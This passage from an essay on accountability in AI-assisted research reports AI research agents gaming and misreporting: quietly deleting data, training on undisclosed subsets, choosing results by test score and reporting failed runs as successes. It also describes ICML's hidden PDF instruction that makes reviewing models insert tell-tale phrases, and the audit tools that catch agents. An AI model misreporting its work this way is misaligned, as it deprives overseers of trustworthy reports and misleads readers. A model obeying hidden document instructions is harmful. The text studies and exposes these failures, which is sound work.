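*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warns about the opposite mistake, in which people blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters, one of which clogged that night. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but thinks the coverage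 left out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

Moral crumple zones do not always form. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to the technician that it had delivered nothing. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones to form mostly in the immediate aftermath of well-publicised accidents.

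If the wheat paper were publicly discredited, the supervisor would be an obvious person to blame, because her name is on it and few readers would know about the sensors. Some of that blame would be fair, because she had time, no alarms were going off, and she could have asked what "cleaned" meant. Her position would be much closer to the reactor operators' if the agent had kept no log and its summary had not mentioned cleaning.

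An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, adds that people in this position correct the machine's mistakes before anyone notices, and the machine gets the credit for being reliable. If the student had quietly repaired the agent's output every morning for months, his supervisor might reasonably have concluded that it needed little checking.

### Unowned judgment and ownership checkpoints

Ye wrote the paper for a workshop at CSCW 2026, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. The workshop's proposal, *Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), describes an exercise in which participants get a finished report, its drafts and a log of every interaction with the agents. The participants have to decide whose idea the central framing was, whose position won when two collaborators disagreed, and who should answer for the central claim if it is wrong.

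The organisers predict that the log will not settle any of this. Because they also prepare the materials, the exercise can illustrate their view but not test it. But they are clearly right about the last question, who ought to have caught the mistake. A log can show that the agent deleted 40 pots at three in the morning, but the answer to that question depends on what a supervisor owes her students and readers.

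Ye calls the underlying problem "unowned judgment", a claim or decision shaped by AI that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. The deletion is a good example, since neither the student nor the supervisor knew about it or would have defended it.

Ye proposes ownership checkpoints as the remedy. An institution decides in advance which judgments need an owner, who must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. In peer review, the assessment of novelty, the list of weaknesses and the final recommendation might need owners, but language editing would not. One click may be enough at an ordinary checkpoint, but at an ownership checkpoint the owner must also be able to defend what they approve.

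If the laboratory had required the student to explain any excluded data, he would probably have asked his supervisor about the 40 missing pots, and she would have recognised the zeros. This requirement works only if the laboratory realises beforehand that excluding data is a judgment worth defending, and many people would call it housekeeping. A lazy researcher could also have a model write the explanation and memorise it. Ye supports the idea with two illustrative cases, so how well it works in practice is still unknown.

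### The ICML reviewers

Peer review is one of those cases, and ICML 2026 is a large real example. The conference had two policies for reviewers: Policy A banned language models, and Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish the review, but not to suggest strengths, weaknesses or questions for the authors. Under both policies, ICML held reviewers "fully responsible for the entire content of their reviews". Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers, and the organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said either was fine.

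The organisers then set a trap, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe in detail:

1. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. There are more than 14 billion such pairs, so a reviewer would be very unlikely to use both by chance.
2. They hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told a language model to include both phrases in the review. In tests, the trick worked more than 80 per cent of the time with most models.
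3. They searched the Policy A reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

ICML caught 506 people using a model in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total. It deleted these reviews, removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using a model in more than half of their reviews, and rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions. With certain exceptions, every ICML paper must have an author who reviews other papers (Library Learning Space, 2026), and 398 of the 506 were reviewing on behalf of the rejected papers. The other 108 had no active submission that depended on their reviewing, so they did not lose a paper for the same offence.

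Ye objects that this kind of detection reveals little about which parts of a review the person delegated, or whether they could defend it. A reviewer who wrote her own objections and had a model polish them could lose a paper, while one who rephrased a model's objections in his own words could avoid the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not judge the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions, and say they acted because the reviewers had agreed to a rule and broken it.

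That is a good defence, because some authors had insisted that nobody feed their papers to a language model, and a reviewer can break that promise while writing an excellent review. The trap also mostly catches people who upload a paper and paste in the answer, and they are probably the least able to defend what they submit. But it cannot enforce Policy B's rule against delegating judgment, which is much closer to what Ye wants, because the phrases might appear in a review that a model had only polished.

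The penalty is harder to justify on grounds of control, because when a paper had several authors, all of them lost it over a review that only one had written. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes a critic of a similar scheme at NeurIPS, who thinks reviewers get too much blame because they are "the visible point of failure". Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, calls the method "viable and feasible".

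For 2026, ICLR instead held reviewers to the same disclosure rule as authors and forbade them from making false or misleading claims, whether or not they had used a language model. This makes the content of a review matter more, but somebody has to read the reviews closely enough to find the false claims.

### A named verifier for each contribution

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper for ICML in July 2026, proposes a more systematic way to give judgments an owner. A paper would declare what AI contributed, using standard categories such as suggesting a hypothesis, analysing data or writing code. Under what Mo calls accountability mapping, standards would also specify which person is responsible for verifying each contribution. For the wheat study, the list might look like this:

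| What the agent did | Who verifies it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted 40 pots | Supervisor | Compares the readings with what the sensors record when a plant dies |
| Compared survival rates | Student | Repeats the comparison with and without the deleted pots |
| Summarised earlier studies | Student | Reads the studies |

It matters a lot who is named. If the student's name were in all three rows, the person verifying the deletion would be unable to recognise the mistake. A laboratory could even use the list to create a moral crumple zone by making its most junior member the verifier for everything.

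Mo proposes managing the amount of checking by varying its depth. Software would check formats and basic statistics, people would inspect random samples and anything flagged as odd, and high-stakes claims would get a full review. But sampling can easily miss rare errors. In one of Mo's examples, an AI system suggests 10,000 compounds, and 1 per cent of the suggestions are based on quirks in the data instead of real biology. A verifier who inspects 100 at random has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing none of the bad ones. She would have to inspect about 300 to reduce this to 5 per cent, and she would still have to recognise the bad suggestions among them.

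### How much falls on each party

If responsibility follows judgment and control, the first step is to ask what each party could have understood and changed.

| Party | Could it have understood the mistake? | Could it have prevented or corrected it? |
|---|---|---|
| Student (the user) | Only with help, since he did not know the sensors | Yes, by opening the log and asking |
| Supervisor | Yes, at once | Yes, by asking about the cleaning before she signed |
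| University | Not this mistake, but it could know how closely staff check agents' work | Indirectly, through training, workloads and rules |
| Company | Not this mistake, but it could know that its agents delete data | Indirectly, by having the summary list every deletion |

Exact percentages would be no more meaningful than Lenat's 60/40 split, but a rough ranking is possible. The supervisor probably has the largest share of the responsibility, because she had the knowledge to recognise the mistake and the power to hold back the paper. The student comes next, because he could have found out what the agent had deleted without understanding the sensors.

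The university's share of the responsibility depends on how it treats its staff. If it gave the supervisor fifteen doctoral students and promoted people by counting their papers, it made the supervisor likely to sign hastily, much as the managers at Three Mile Island helped create the conditions for the accident.

The company could not have predicted this particular deletion. But Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers, even if it can't control what the machine later does. Mo wants developers to log agents' actions by default and keep stable versions of their models. A company that hid deletions from its users would deserve a much larger share of the responsibility, whatever its terms of service said about checking.

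This ranking is about blame, and other duties may fall on different parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, or who must legally pay for harm. Cooper and colleagues add that an institution can make someone accountable because of their position or their ability to explain what happened, even if they did not directly cause the harm. The journal can therefore expect the student and supervisor to correct the paper and the company to fix its summaries.

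### Degrees, shares and surveillance

Critics object that control comes in degrees. A supervisor might have had five minutes with the draft or five days, and no obvious line separates enough control from too little. The view can allow for this because blame comes in degrees too, and Matthias says that an operator with reduced control bears less responsibility or none. A worse problem is that people could escape blame by arranging to have less control, since a supervisor who never opens a log would be less open to blame than one who opens it and misses something.

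The best reply is to judge her by the control she could reasonably have had. She decided to let students run agents overnight without reading the logs, and she can answer for that even if she knew nothing about the 40 pots. However, people will disagree about what is reasonable when an agent's log is thousands of pages long.

Another objection, raised by supporters of the human-only rule, is that people who share responsibility may leave the checking to each other. In the earlier calculation, a check was worth up to ten hours of the signer's time. If four parties split the loss from exposure equally, it is worth only two and a half hours to each, so none of them would do a five-hour check that a single signer would have done.

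Supporters can avoid this by dividing the blame but not the duty to answer. Ownership checkpoints and named verifiers can both work this way if each judgment has one owner, who cannot refer the journal's questions to the other three parties. In practice, this is close to the publishers' rule that authors answer for everything. The main differences are that the owner must have had the means to check, and that the university and the company can still be blamed even though somebody else signed.

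The third objection concerns privacy. An investigator may need detailed records to find out who could have changed a decision, and a supervisor could use the same records to watch her students. She might think less of a student who asked an agent to explain a basic statistical test. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI from colleagues because it could look like laziness. Mo acknowledges that compulsory logging could discourage exploratory work and expose sensitive data.

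Ye replies that ownership checkpoints do not require a record of every prompt. People would document who takes responsibility for the important judgments, and could disclose help from AI without automatically losing credit. This would keep the student's midnight question private, but it would not have exposed the deletion unless someone had put a checkpoint there. Finding the deletion without a checkpoint requires the full log. A university could store the log where supervisors cannot browse it, and open it only when someone challenges a result. If students do not trust this arrangement, they will probably move the work they find embarrassing to private accounts, leaving gaps in the log.

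## Whether human steering improves the research

The supervisor in the wheat study could have saved the paper by asking one question about the missing pots. But a supervisor can make a project worse, such as by insisting on her favourite hypothesis after the data contradict it. Anyone who wants people and agents to share decisions needs evidence that human steering helps on average, and by enough to justify the scientist's time.

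Citing a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, Emami and colleagues concede that teams of people and AI rarely beat their best member. They think this may partly reflect what researchers have chosen to study, because incentives favour work on autonomous systems and experiments with people are expensive. Showing that steering helps is also easier than showing synergy, which requires a team to beat both the person and the AI. Steered agents only have to beat the same agents working alone.

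### Seven modes on the same ten topics

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared seven modes of human involvement within one system. The system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from defining the topic to checking the citations. Three agents with different roles debate the hypotheses, and three more debate the results. If an experiment fails, the system repairs it or returns to pick a new hypothesis. The modes differ in where in this process an expert gives guidance. Each mode ran on the same ten machine-learning topics, all small enough for one processor core to handle in under ten minutes.

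| Mode | Where the expert steps in | Valid papers | Average score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 25% |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality review | 10 of 10 | 5.03 | 50% |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 of 10 | 4.28 | 37.5% |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, final quality review | 6 of 10 | 5.08 | 50% |
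| CoPilot | All six points in the two rows above | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 87.5% |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 of 10 | 4.86 | 42.9% |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages, mostly just to approve | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 50% |

A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. CoPilot did much better than the rest, and its papers scored an average of 3.2 points higher than Full-Auto's. Stepping in at all 23 stages raised scores by only 1.2 points.

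The scores and acceptance rates leave out runs that produced no valid paper, which makes the modes that failed more often look better. Thirteen of the 70 runs failed, eleven of them at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper without usable measurements. Across all ten topics, CoPilot produced seven accepted papers, Gate-Only and Step-by-Step five each, Full-Auto two, and the other modes three each. If every failed run scored zero, CoPilot would average 5.8 and Step-by-Step 5.2, a much smaller lead. Someone who needs a usable paper every time might prefer Gate-Only, which never failed and requires half as much guidance as CoPilot.

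Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment each include three of CoPilot's six intervention points. Early guidance alone raised the average score by 0.25 points over Full-Auto and late guidance alone by 1.05, but together they raised it by 3.24. Liu and colleagues explain this convincingly. Early guidance makes the experiment feasible. On one topic, it cut a design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. But the resulting paper can still claim too much. Late guidance can correct the claims, but it can't supply measurements the experiment never produced.

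One topic was a comparison of cross-validation methods, which estimate how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly testing it on data held back from training. Full-Auto planned eight methods and got the same result for all of them, with zero bias and zero variance. An automatic check flagged this, but the system still wrote a complete paper. Because the zeros were real measurements, the system's safeguard against invented numbers did not block them. In CoPilot mode, the system was guided to make sure the methods gave different results, to keep the slowest one within the time limit, and to claim nothing that was missing from the logs. It then found differences among nine procedures, and the paper's score rose from 4 to 8.

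Liu and colleagues also compared CoPilot with Full-Auto on 25 topics, this time grading the code, experiments and analysis instead of a finished paper. Two AI reviewers gave CoPilot 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596. About four fifths of the difference came from the analysis of results. The scores for running the code were nearly the same, at 0.578 for CoPilot and 0.562 for Full-Auto, so the guidance seems to have helped the agents interpret their experiments much more than carry them out.

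### The scripted experts

Liu and colleagues scripted the interventions in the comparison of the seven modes, so no live expert took part. The script for the cross-validation topic pointed almost exactly at what had gone wrong in the autonomous run. A real scientist might be busy, worry about something else, or give bad advice. The experiment therefore tests how much good advice helps at each stage, but people may give good advice less often.

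The scoring is also uncertain. The two scores for the cross-validation papers came from AutoResearchClaw's own quality gate, where CoPilot also receives guidance. Liu and colleagues do not say who or what scored the other papers. If the gate scored those too, some of the improvement could come from advice on how to score well there. Their intervention counts also conflict, with 19 for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step in the text but 6 and 23 in the results table. Each mode has so few papers that a single one changes the acceptance rate by 10 to 17 percentage points.

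Step-by-Step's score is the hardest to explain. Each mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have had all of CoPilot's advice plus 17 extra interventions. Yet it scored 2.16 points lower than CoPilot on matched topics. Liu and colleagues think the extra approvals added noise without information. They may be right, but with so few topics, chance could explain much of the gap. They also cite an earlier system, Agent Laboratory, whose developers reported that human participation at each stage improved quality.

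CoPilot can also stop at other times through a mechanism called SmartPause, which estimates how uncertain the system is at each stage and, when this passes a threshold, asks the researcher to decide. It learns to pause more often at stages where she tends to overrule the system and less often where she usually approves. This could save a careful scientist a lot of time, but a hurried one who approves everything would train the system to stop asking. SmartPause also responds to uncertainty but not to the harm a mistake would do, which Horvitz's rule takes into account. The agent in the wheat study may have estimated little uncertainty about whether the zeros were sensor faults, in which case SmartPause might not have stopped it. None of the seven modes tests SmartPause on its own.

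Running the agents again is a cheap alternative to steering. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran Full-Auto three times on each topic and kept the best result. The average score was 5.62, higher than for Gate-Only or Step-by-Step, although only three of the ten papers reached 5. The comparison is a little unfair because the steered modes had one attempt each. But a run costs $3 to $15 in model fees, so three cost at most $45, probably less than an hour of an expert's time.

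### When the agents finish without help

*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from steering. Its system, PaperClaw, breaks an idea into hypotheses and sets in advance what would count as support for each one. It checks that an experiment is feasible, runs it, and adds follow-up hypotheses only after a positive result. When it judges the evidence sufficient for a paper, it stops and writes one. A person can step in at any stage, for instance to redirect the next hypothesis or ask for a new draft, and the system then re-runs only the affected stages.

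Claude graded one finished paper from an autonomous run and one from a steered run. Ye and colleagues write that the two tied at 7.0 out of 10, although their table gives the autonomous paper 6.5. Both papers got 7.0 for soundness and 7.5 for experimental rigour. The steered paper's largest advantage was in clarity (8.0 against 7.1). Another autonomous run stalled after the feasibility check, and its draft, which contained no measured results, scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering mainly improves the weakest runs.

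This is plausible, but they do not report testing whether a person could have rescued the stalled run by steering it. The two finished papers were also on different topics, so the autonomous system may have had an easier subject. With only one paper on each side, the tie is weak evidence that steering makes no difference to a run that goes well.

PaperClaw's and AutoResearchClaw's scores can't be compared directly either. Each system's steered papers got about 7 in its own developers' evaluation, but when Claude graded AutoResearchClaw's published examples for the PaperClaw study, it gave them 4.3. If the PaperClaw result holds up, one explanation is that PaperClaw already does some of what an expert did for AutoResearchClaw. A feasibility check and a fixed standard of success are forms of early guidance, and a developer needs to write them only once.

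### Choosing the next hypothesis

DiscoveryAgent gives the scientist a narrower role than CoPilot does, and concentrates her decisions on the choice of what to test next. A round goes roughly like this:

1. An agent reads the findings so far and proposes several hypotheses, each with a justification and a plan for testing it.
2. The scientist accepts one, edits it, asks for others or writes her own. She can first question an audit agent about the earlier work, and she can add general instructions, such as avoiding causal language.
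3. A director agent tests the hypothesis without her. It sends one request at a time to agents that write code or search the literature, usually up to a limit of 10 or 25 requests.
4. The system adds the results to its memory, including the negative ones, and returns to the scientist.

In autonomous mode, the system tests whatever hypothesis it has proposed.

*DiscoveryAgent* compares the two modes on the problem of predicting how swapping one amino acid for another changes what a protein does. The agents had 555,501 measured variants to learn from, and the researchers held back another 140,810 for the final test. These came from 217 sets of laboratory measurements. For each set, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, which is 1 if the predictions put the variants in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are useless.

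The steered run had a median correlation of 0.551 and the autonomous run 0.531. The steered run did better on 134 of the 217 sets, which is unlikely to be a coincidence (p = 0.0006). The two runs ranked second and third among 113 prediction methods. The scientist, who had experience in modelling proteins, guided the system towards learning the effects of mutations directly from the measurements. The autonomous system instead combined scores from existing models.

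The steered run scored 0.020 higher than the autonomous run, but a better model may explain the difference. The autonomous run used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write and run the code, while the steered run used the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 for its first eight rounds and Sonnet for the last three. The researchers also tested an ordinary coding agent on the same problem, and it scored 0.505 with Sonnet and 0.530 with Opus. That gap of 0.025 could account for the steered run's whole improvement, though the gap might itself be partly luck. *DiscoveryAgent* acknowledges that differences in models and budgets make it impossible to credit steering alone.

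The low p-value is good evidence that one finished predictor was better than the other, but each mode produced only one, so it does not show that the mode made the difference. If the researchers had run each mode ten times, some autonomous runs might also have produced a predictor that learned directly from the measurements.

DiscoveryAgent also did well without a scientist on a task with a clear score. In four rounds, it built a program that sorts variable stars into seven types with 86.2 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 83.6 per cent for a model based on features that experts had designed. There was no steered run for comparison, so it is unknown whether a scientist would have improved the result.

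### Questions that get no real answer

Scientists can choose when to step in, but they also depend on agents to ask for help. The agent that Emami and colleagues tested scored 0.39 when it could not ask and 0.24 when it had to ask before every action. However, the only replies it received were automatic messages, not answers from a person.

Many of the agent's 92 questions needed a thoughtful reply. About 71 per cent asked for an assessment of its work, and 25 per cent asked for guidance, such as which of several options the user preferred. An agent that asks whether its plan is sound and is told only to continue may take this as approval.

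The automatic replies removed almost all of the benefits of collaboration but kept its drawbacks. The drop in score is therefore a rough estimate of how much about nine empty exchanges per task hurt performance, at least for GPT-5-mini. Real answers would have to improve the score by more than that for the questions to help.

Step-by-Step may have had the same problem, since most of its interventions were approvals that added nothing. Both experiments are weak evidence that an extra checkpoint can do harm beyond taking up time. It may be better to remove a checkpoint where the scientist has nothing to say.

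### The decisions that benefit most

Human steering is best suited to decisions about what the project is trying to find out. In one of three case studies in *DiscoveryAgent*, an astronomer worked with the system for 16 rounds on estimating the distances of galaxies. The system trained 190 versions of its model, far more than the astronomer could have managed alone. But the astronomer repeatedly had to restate the objective, because it was unclear whether the system should pick out nearby galaxies or estimate the distance of every galaxy as precisely as possible. Improving one did not always improve the other. The astronomer also judged when further searching had stopped being worthwhile. Comparing scores could not have settled either question, because the astronomer had to decide which score mattered and how much more effort to spend improving it.

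Experts also helped by limiting what the agents claimed. In another case study, an economist used DiscoveryAgent to study the cost of home insurance in Florida. The economist wanted to describe who was paying more, but the system kept trying to show what had caused the increase, so the economist had to correct it between rounds. This fits the result from AutoResearchClaw, where guidance improved the analysis far more than it improved code execution.

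It is less clear that people are better at coming up with hypotheses. In the third case study, a biologist used the system to look for genes involved in autoimmune disease. The system tested and rejected several ideas, then in the fifth round suggested looking at genes that are heavily regulated by other genes and also regulate many others. These "relay genes" were linked to autoimmune disease more often than other genes. The researchers then asked Claude Code for 100 hypotheses about the same data. Only one combined the two properties, and the later analysis did not support its prediction.

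The *DiscoveryAgent* team presents this as a success for its way of working, and it probably is. But DiscoveryAgent had four rounds of results to learn from, and Claude Code had none of them when it produced its list, so an autonomous run with the same results might have reached the same idea. The biologist's contribution is easier to see in the editing of the system's draft hypotheses, which often needed substantial changes before they addressed a meaningful biological question.

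Steering between rounds can also miss mistakes made within them. In the third round of the same project, the system had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose as copies of a common ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as related. The biologist would presumably have rejected this method at once, but it was buried in the code, and only an audit after the run revealed it. The mistake undermined the round's conclusion, which was part of the biologist's evidence for choosing what to do next.

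All of this assumes that the person steering knows the field. Emami and colleagues describe a complexity theorist who used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem. The theorist noticed that the draft left out relevant earlier work and that a minor result used in the main proof rested on a false assumption. Emami and colleagues think that without an expert, the same process would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper.

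### A trial that could settle it

None of these comparisons randomly assigned live scientists to different amounts of control. A convincing trial would give the same research questions, models and computing budget to agents working alone and to agents steered by people who know the field. Some steered projects would have a few well-chosen checkpoints, and others would have many. Failed runs would count as failures, and experts who did not know how much steering each paper had received would judge the results.

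A trial of steering would also need many more papers. If steering doubled the share of acceptable papers from 25 to 50 per cent, the trial would need, by a standard calculation, about 58 papers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Liu and colleagues had ten topics. Smaller improvements would require larger groups, although using the same questions in every group could reduce the number somewhat.

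Emami and colleagues favour an even more demanding test, which compares the team with people working alone as well as with agents working alone. They accept that such studies are expensive and hard to reproduce, and suggest starting with cheaper methods such as surveys and records of agents' work. One suggestion is to have a stronger model play the scientist. This would be a good test of whether agents can use advice, but it would share the main weakness of AutoResearchClaw's scripts, because it would not show whether busy scientists give advice worth using.

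The trial should also count the cost of the scientist's time. If she spends four hours steering a project and her time costs $100 an hour, the same money would pay for at least 26 autonomous runs at AutoResearchClaw's prices. A fair comparison would give the unsteered agents those extra runs and have them choose the best one to submit, though an agent that cannot tell a good paper from a page of zeros might choose the wrong one.

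## Whether people can check what they sign

The person who signs a paper is responsible for its mistakes, whether she directed the agents or only read what they wrote. This is fair if she could have found the mistakes. If she couldn't, her signature gives readers someone to contact but little reason to trust the result.

The earlier calculation of when a signer will bother to check used invented values for her chance of finding a serious error, with and without the agents' logs. Researchers have since measured something close to this chance and found that access to the logs makes a large difference.

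### Two AI scientists under test

In May 2026, Nihar Shah told a research-integrity conference in Vancouver that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 had broken the norms of research. An extract from *Science*'s report of the talk, published by Library Learning Space, mentions made-up data and "p-hacking", or running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome. The findings came from a September 2025 preprint by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, *The More You Automate, the Less You See*.

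The researchers invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the models' training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, accepted only if it fits a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The AI scientist has to build a program that learns the rule from examples, test the program and write a paper about it.

Scientists can make a method look good by testing it on easy data. Luo and colleagues therefore offered each AI system 20 datasets and told it to pick four. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty, but when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, the easiest level's share of its choices rose from 18 to 47 per cent.

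Another way to cheat is to train on the test data. To detect this, the researchers flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test answers at random, so a program that had not trained on them should score no more than about 80 or 70 per cent. They found no training on test data. The AI Scientist-v2 did report 100 per cent accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97 per cent in a fourth, but it had used only part of the data or generated its own dataset, and some of its papers did not mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. The reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping.

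NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The preprint's account is milder. The agents seem to have run the experiments they reported, but on data a reader would not know about.

The evidence of selective reporting is stronger. Both systems try several versions of an experiment, and a scoring step picks one to develop or report. Good practice keeps test results out of this choice, because the version with the best test score may have got it by luck. Luo and colleagues took five versions, ranked by their scores on the training and validation data, and swapped the test scores so that the best version had the worst test result. A scoring step that did not use test results would have chosen as before. The AI Scientist-v2 picked the best version 82 per cent of the time before the swap and 31.5 per cent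 after it. It never picked the worst version before the swap, but did so 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory moved in the same direction but less sharply, with its rate of picking the best version falling from 78.5 to 43.5 per cent.

This is partly a design fault, since the developers let the scoring step see the test results. They could fix it by withholding those results until the end. Until they do, the user gets a paper with inflated results and no sign that anything is wrong.

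The researchers also tested whether the two systems chose whichever of two valid measures made their results look better. They found no evidence of this, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure came first in its instructions.

### How hard the problems were to find

For each of these practices, Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check 200 projects, half of which had the problem. The researchers planted some of the problems by hand, because the systems had rarely or never produced them.

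| Practice | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as chance. Selective reporting was the hardest to detect even with full records, and the model caught 32 per cent of cases from the paper alone.

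An editor could not simply act on these verdicts. Given logs and code, the model caught 78 per cent of the flawed projects but also flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. If one paper in ten were flawed, it would correctly flag about eight of every 100 papers and wrongly flag 27, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

The developers answered that nobody should use the systems without supervision. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and noted that such systems carry disclaimers about human oversight. Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, said his team did not advocate publishing the output as it is. The advice is sensible, but a user who follows it by reading the paper carefully could still miss all of these problems, because finding them requires the logs and the time to read them.

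Both systems date from 2025, and newer models are more honest in some tests. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents research problems based on 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check on 11 of the 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed at least one check every time. In total, 114 of the 135 submissions failed. Most of these failures involved work that the agent claimed but never did, or numbers that contradicted its own records, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of how agents misreport numbers. Astra's result is a big improvement, but someone who signs its papers without checking them would still sign one with an integrity failure about one time in four.

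Agents seem most likely to misreport when something breaks. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of honesty under pressure to finish a task, cites studies of agents' logs that found agents generating placeholder data after a failed run and reporting the results as if the analysis had worked. The failure appears in the log, but the paper may look the same as one from a successful run.

### References that nobody looked up

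Anyone can detect an invented reference by looking it up, without access to logs. Invented references are therefore a good test of whether people check what they easily could.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 confirmed hallucinated references in 51 papers (53 according to a heading on the same page), or about 1 per cent of those scanned. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. One reference credits "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another has an author called "Firstname Lastname". Some others are distorted versions of real papers, with the wrong title or a made-up list of authors. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding many hallucinations, but it published the list, so readers can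 look up each entry.

In 2026, reviewers for ACL, a leading conference on language processing, also found non-existent references in many submissions, which the organisers rejected without further review. In final checks, the conference then found more than 100 accepted papers that cited literature that does not exist. In its statement on rejecting such papers, the conference described a citation as a formal assertion of a relationship between works and warned that an invented one can spread as later papers copy it.

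If it takes a minute to look up a reference, an author can check 50 in less than an hour and would very likely find an invented one. These authors could have checked, and either didn't or did it badly. Better access to records would not have helped them. They are much easier to blame than somebody who took a paper by The AI Scientist-v2 on trust because its logs were unreadable.

An invented reference does not prove that a paper's results are wrong, and the NeurIPS board said that the content was "not necessarily invalidated". A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), objects that the board seems to tolerate some fictional evidence if it was included by honest mistake. The post also describes a researcher who, just before a deadline, gave a model a complete and correct list of references and asked it only to fix the formatting.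 The model added a paper that does not exist, with the researcher as one of its authors. Because a model can add errors to a list that was already correct, the final check has to come after the model's last edit.

### Asking another model for a review

A signer without much time might ask a second model to review the draft. In *NORA*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe their system for carrying out research on geographical data and compare model and human reviews of its manuscripts. Six specialists and three language models scored three of the manuscripts on qualities such as novelty and rigour. The specialists gave an average of 6.01 out of 10, and the models gave 7.73.

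Three manuscripts are a very small sample, but *Agent Laboratory* (2025), the paper that introduced that system, reports an even larger gap. Human reviewers gave the system's papers about 3.8 out of 10, which was 2.3 points lower than automated reviewers did. The average accepted paper at NeurIPS 2024 scored 5.85, below the automated score and far above the human one. Human scores also did not predict the automated ones, so an author could not correct for the automated reviewers' leniency by subtracting a fixed number of points.

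Some models are harsher reviewers, as GPT-5 was at the Agents4Science conference. But all these reviewers judged a finished manuscript, so even a stricter one would have trouble noticing that an agent had swapped the dataset if the manuscript did not mention it.

### DiscoveryAgent's auditors

An audit agent works from the research records. DiscoveryAgent saves every action, report and version of the code, so a scientist can ask its audit agents where a number came from or have them reproduce a result.

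The developers first tested the auditors without people. They took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They did this five times with different sets of claims. The auditor had to find the altered claims and cite evidence from the records. Its score, called F1, combines two fractions:

- precision = correct flags / all flags
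- recall = altered claims found / all altered claims
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. If an auditor flags 25 claims and is right about 24, its precision is 0.96, and if its recall is also 0.96, so is its F1. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, DiscoveryAgent scored 0.965.

Without the records, the same model scored 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the model must have missed most of the altered claims. These are hard to spot because a false number in a well-written report looks much like a true one.

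The way a system organises its records also matters. Auditors did worse with the records of Kosmos and of an ordinary coding agent. The researchers altered Kosmos's report to give the coverage of one type of measurement as 58.7 per cent instead of 44.3. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they consulted only pointed to another file with the right figure. The researchers also deleted a warning from the coding agent's report that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Access to the logs may do little good if nobody has organised them.

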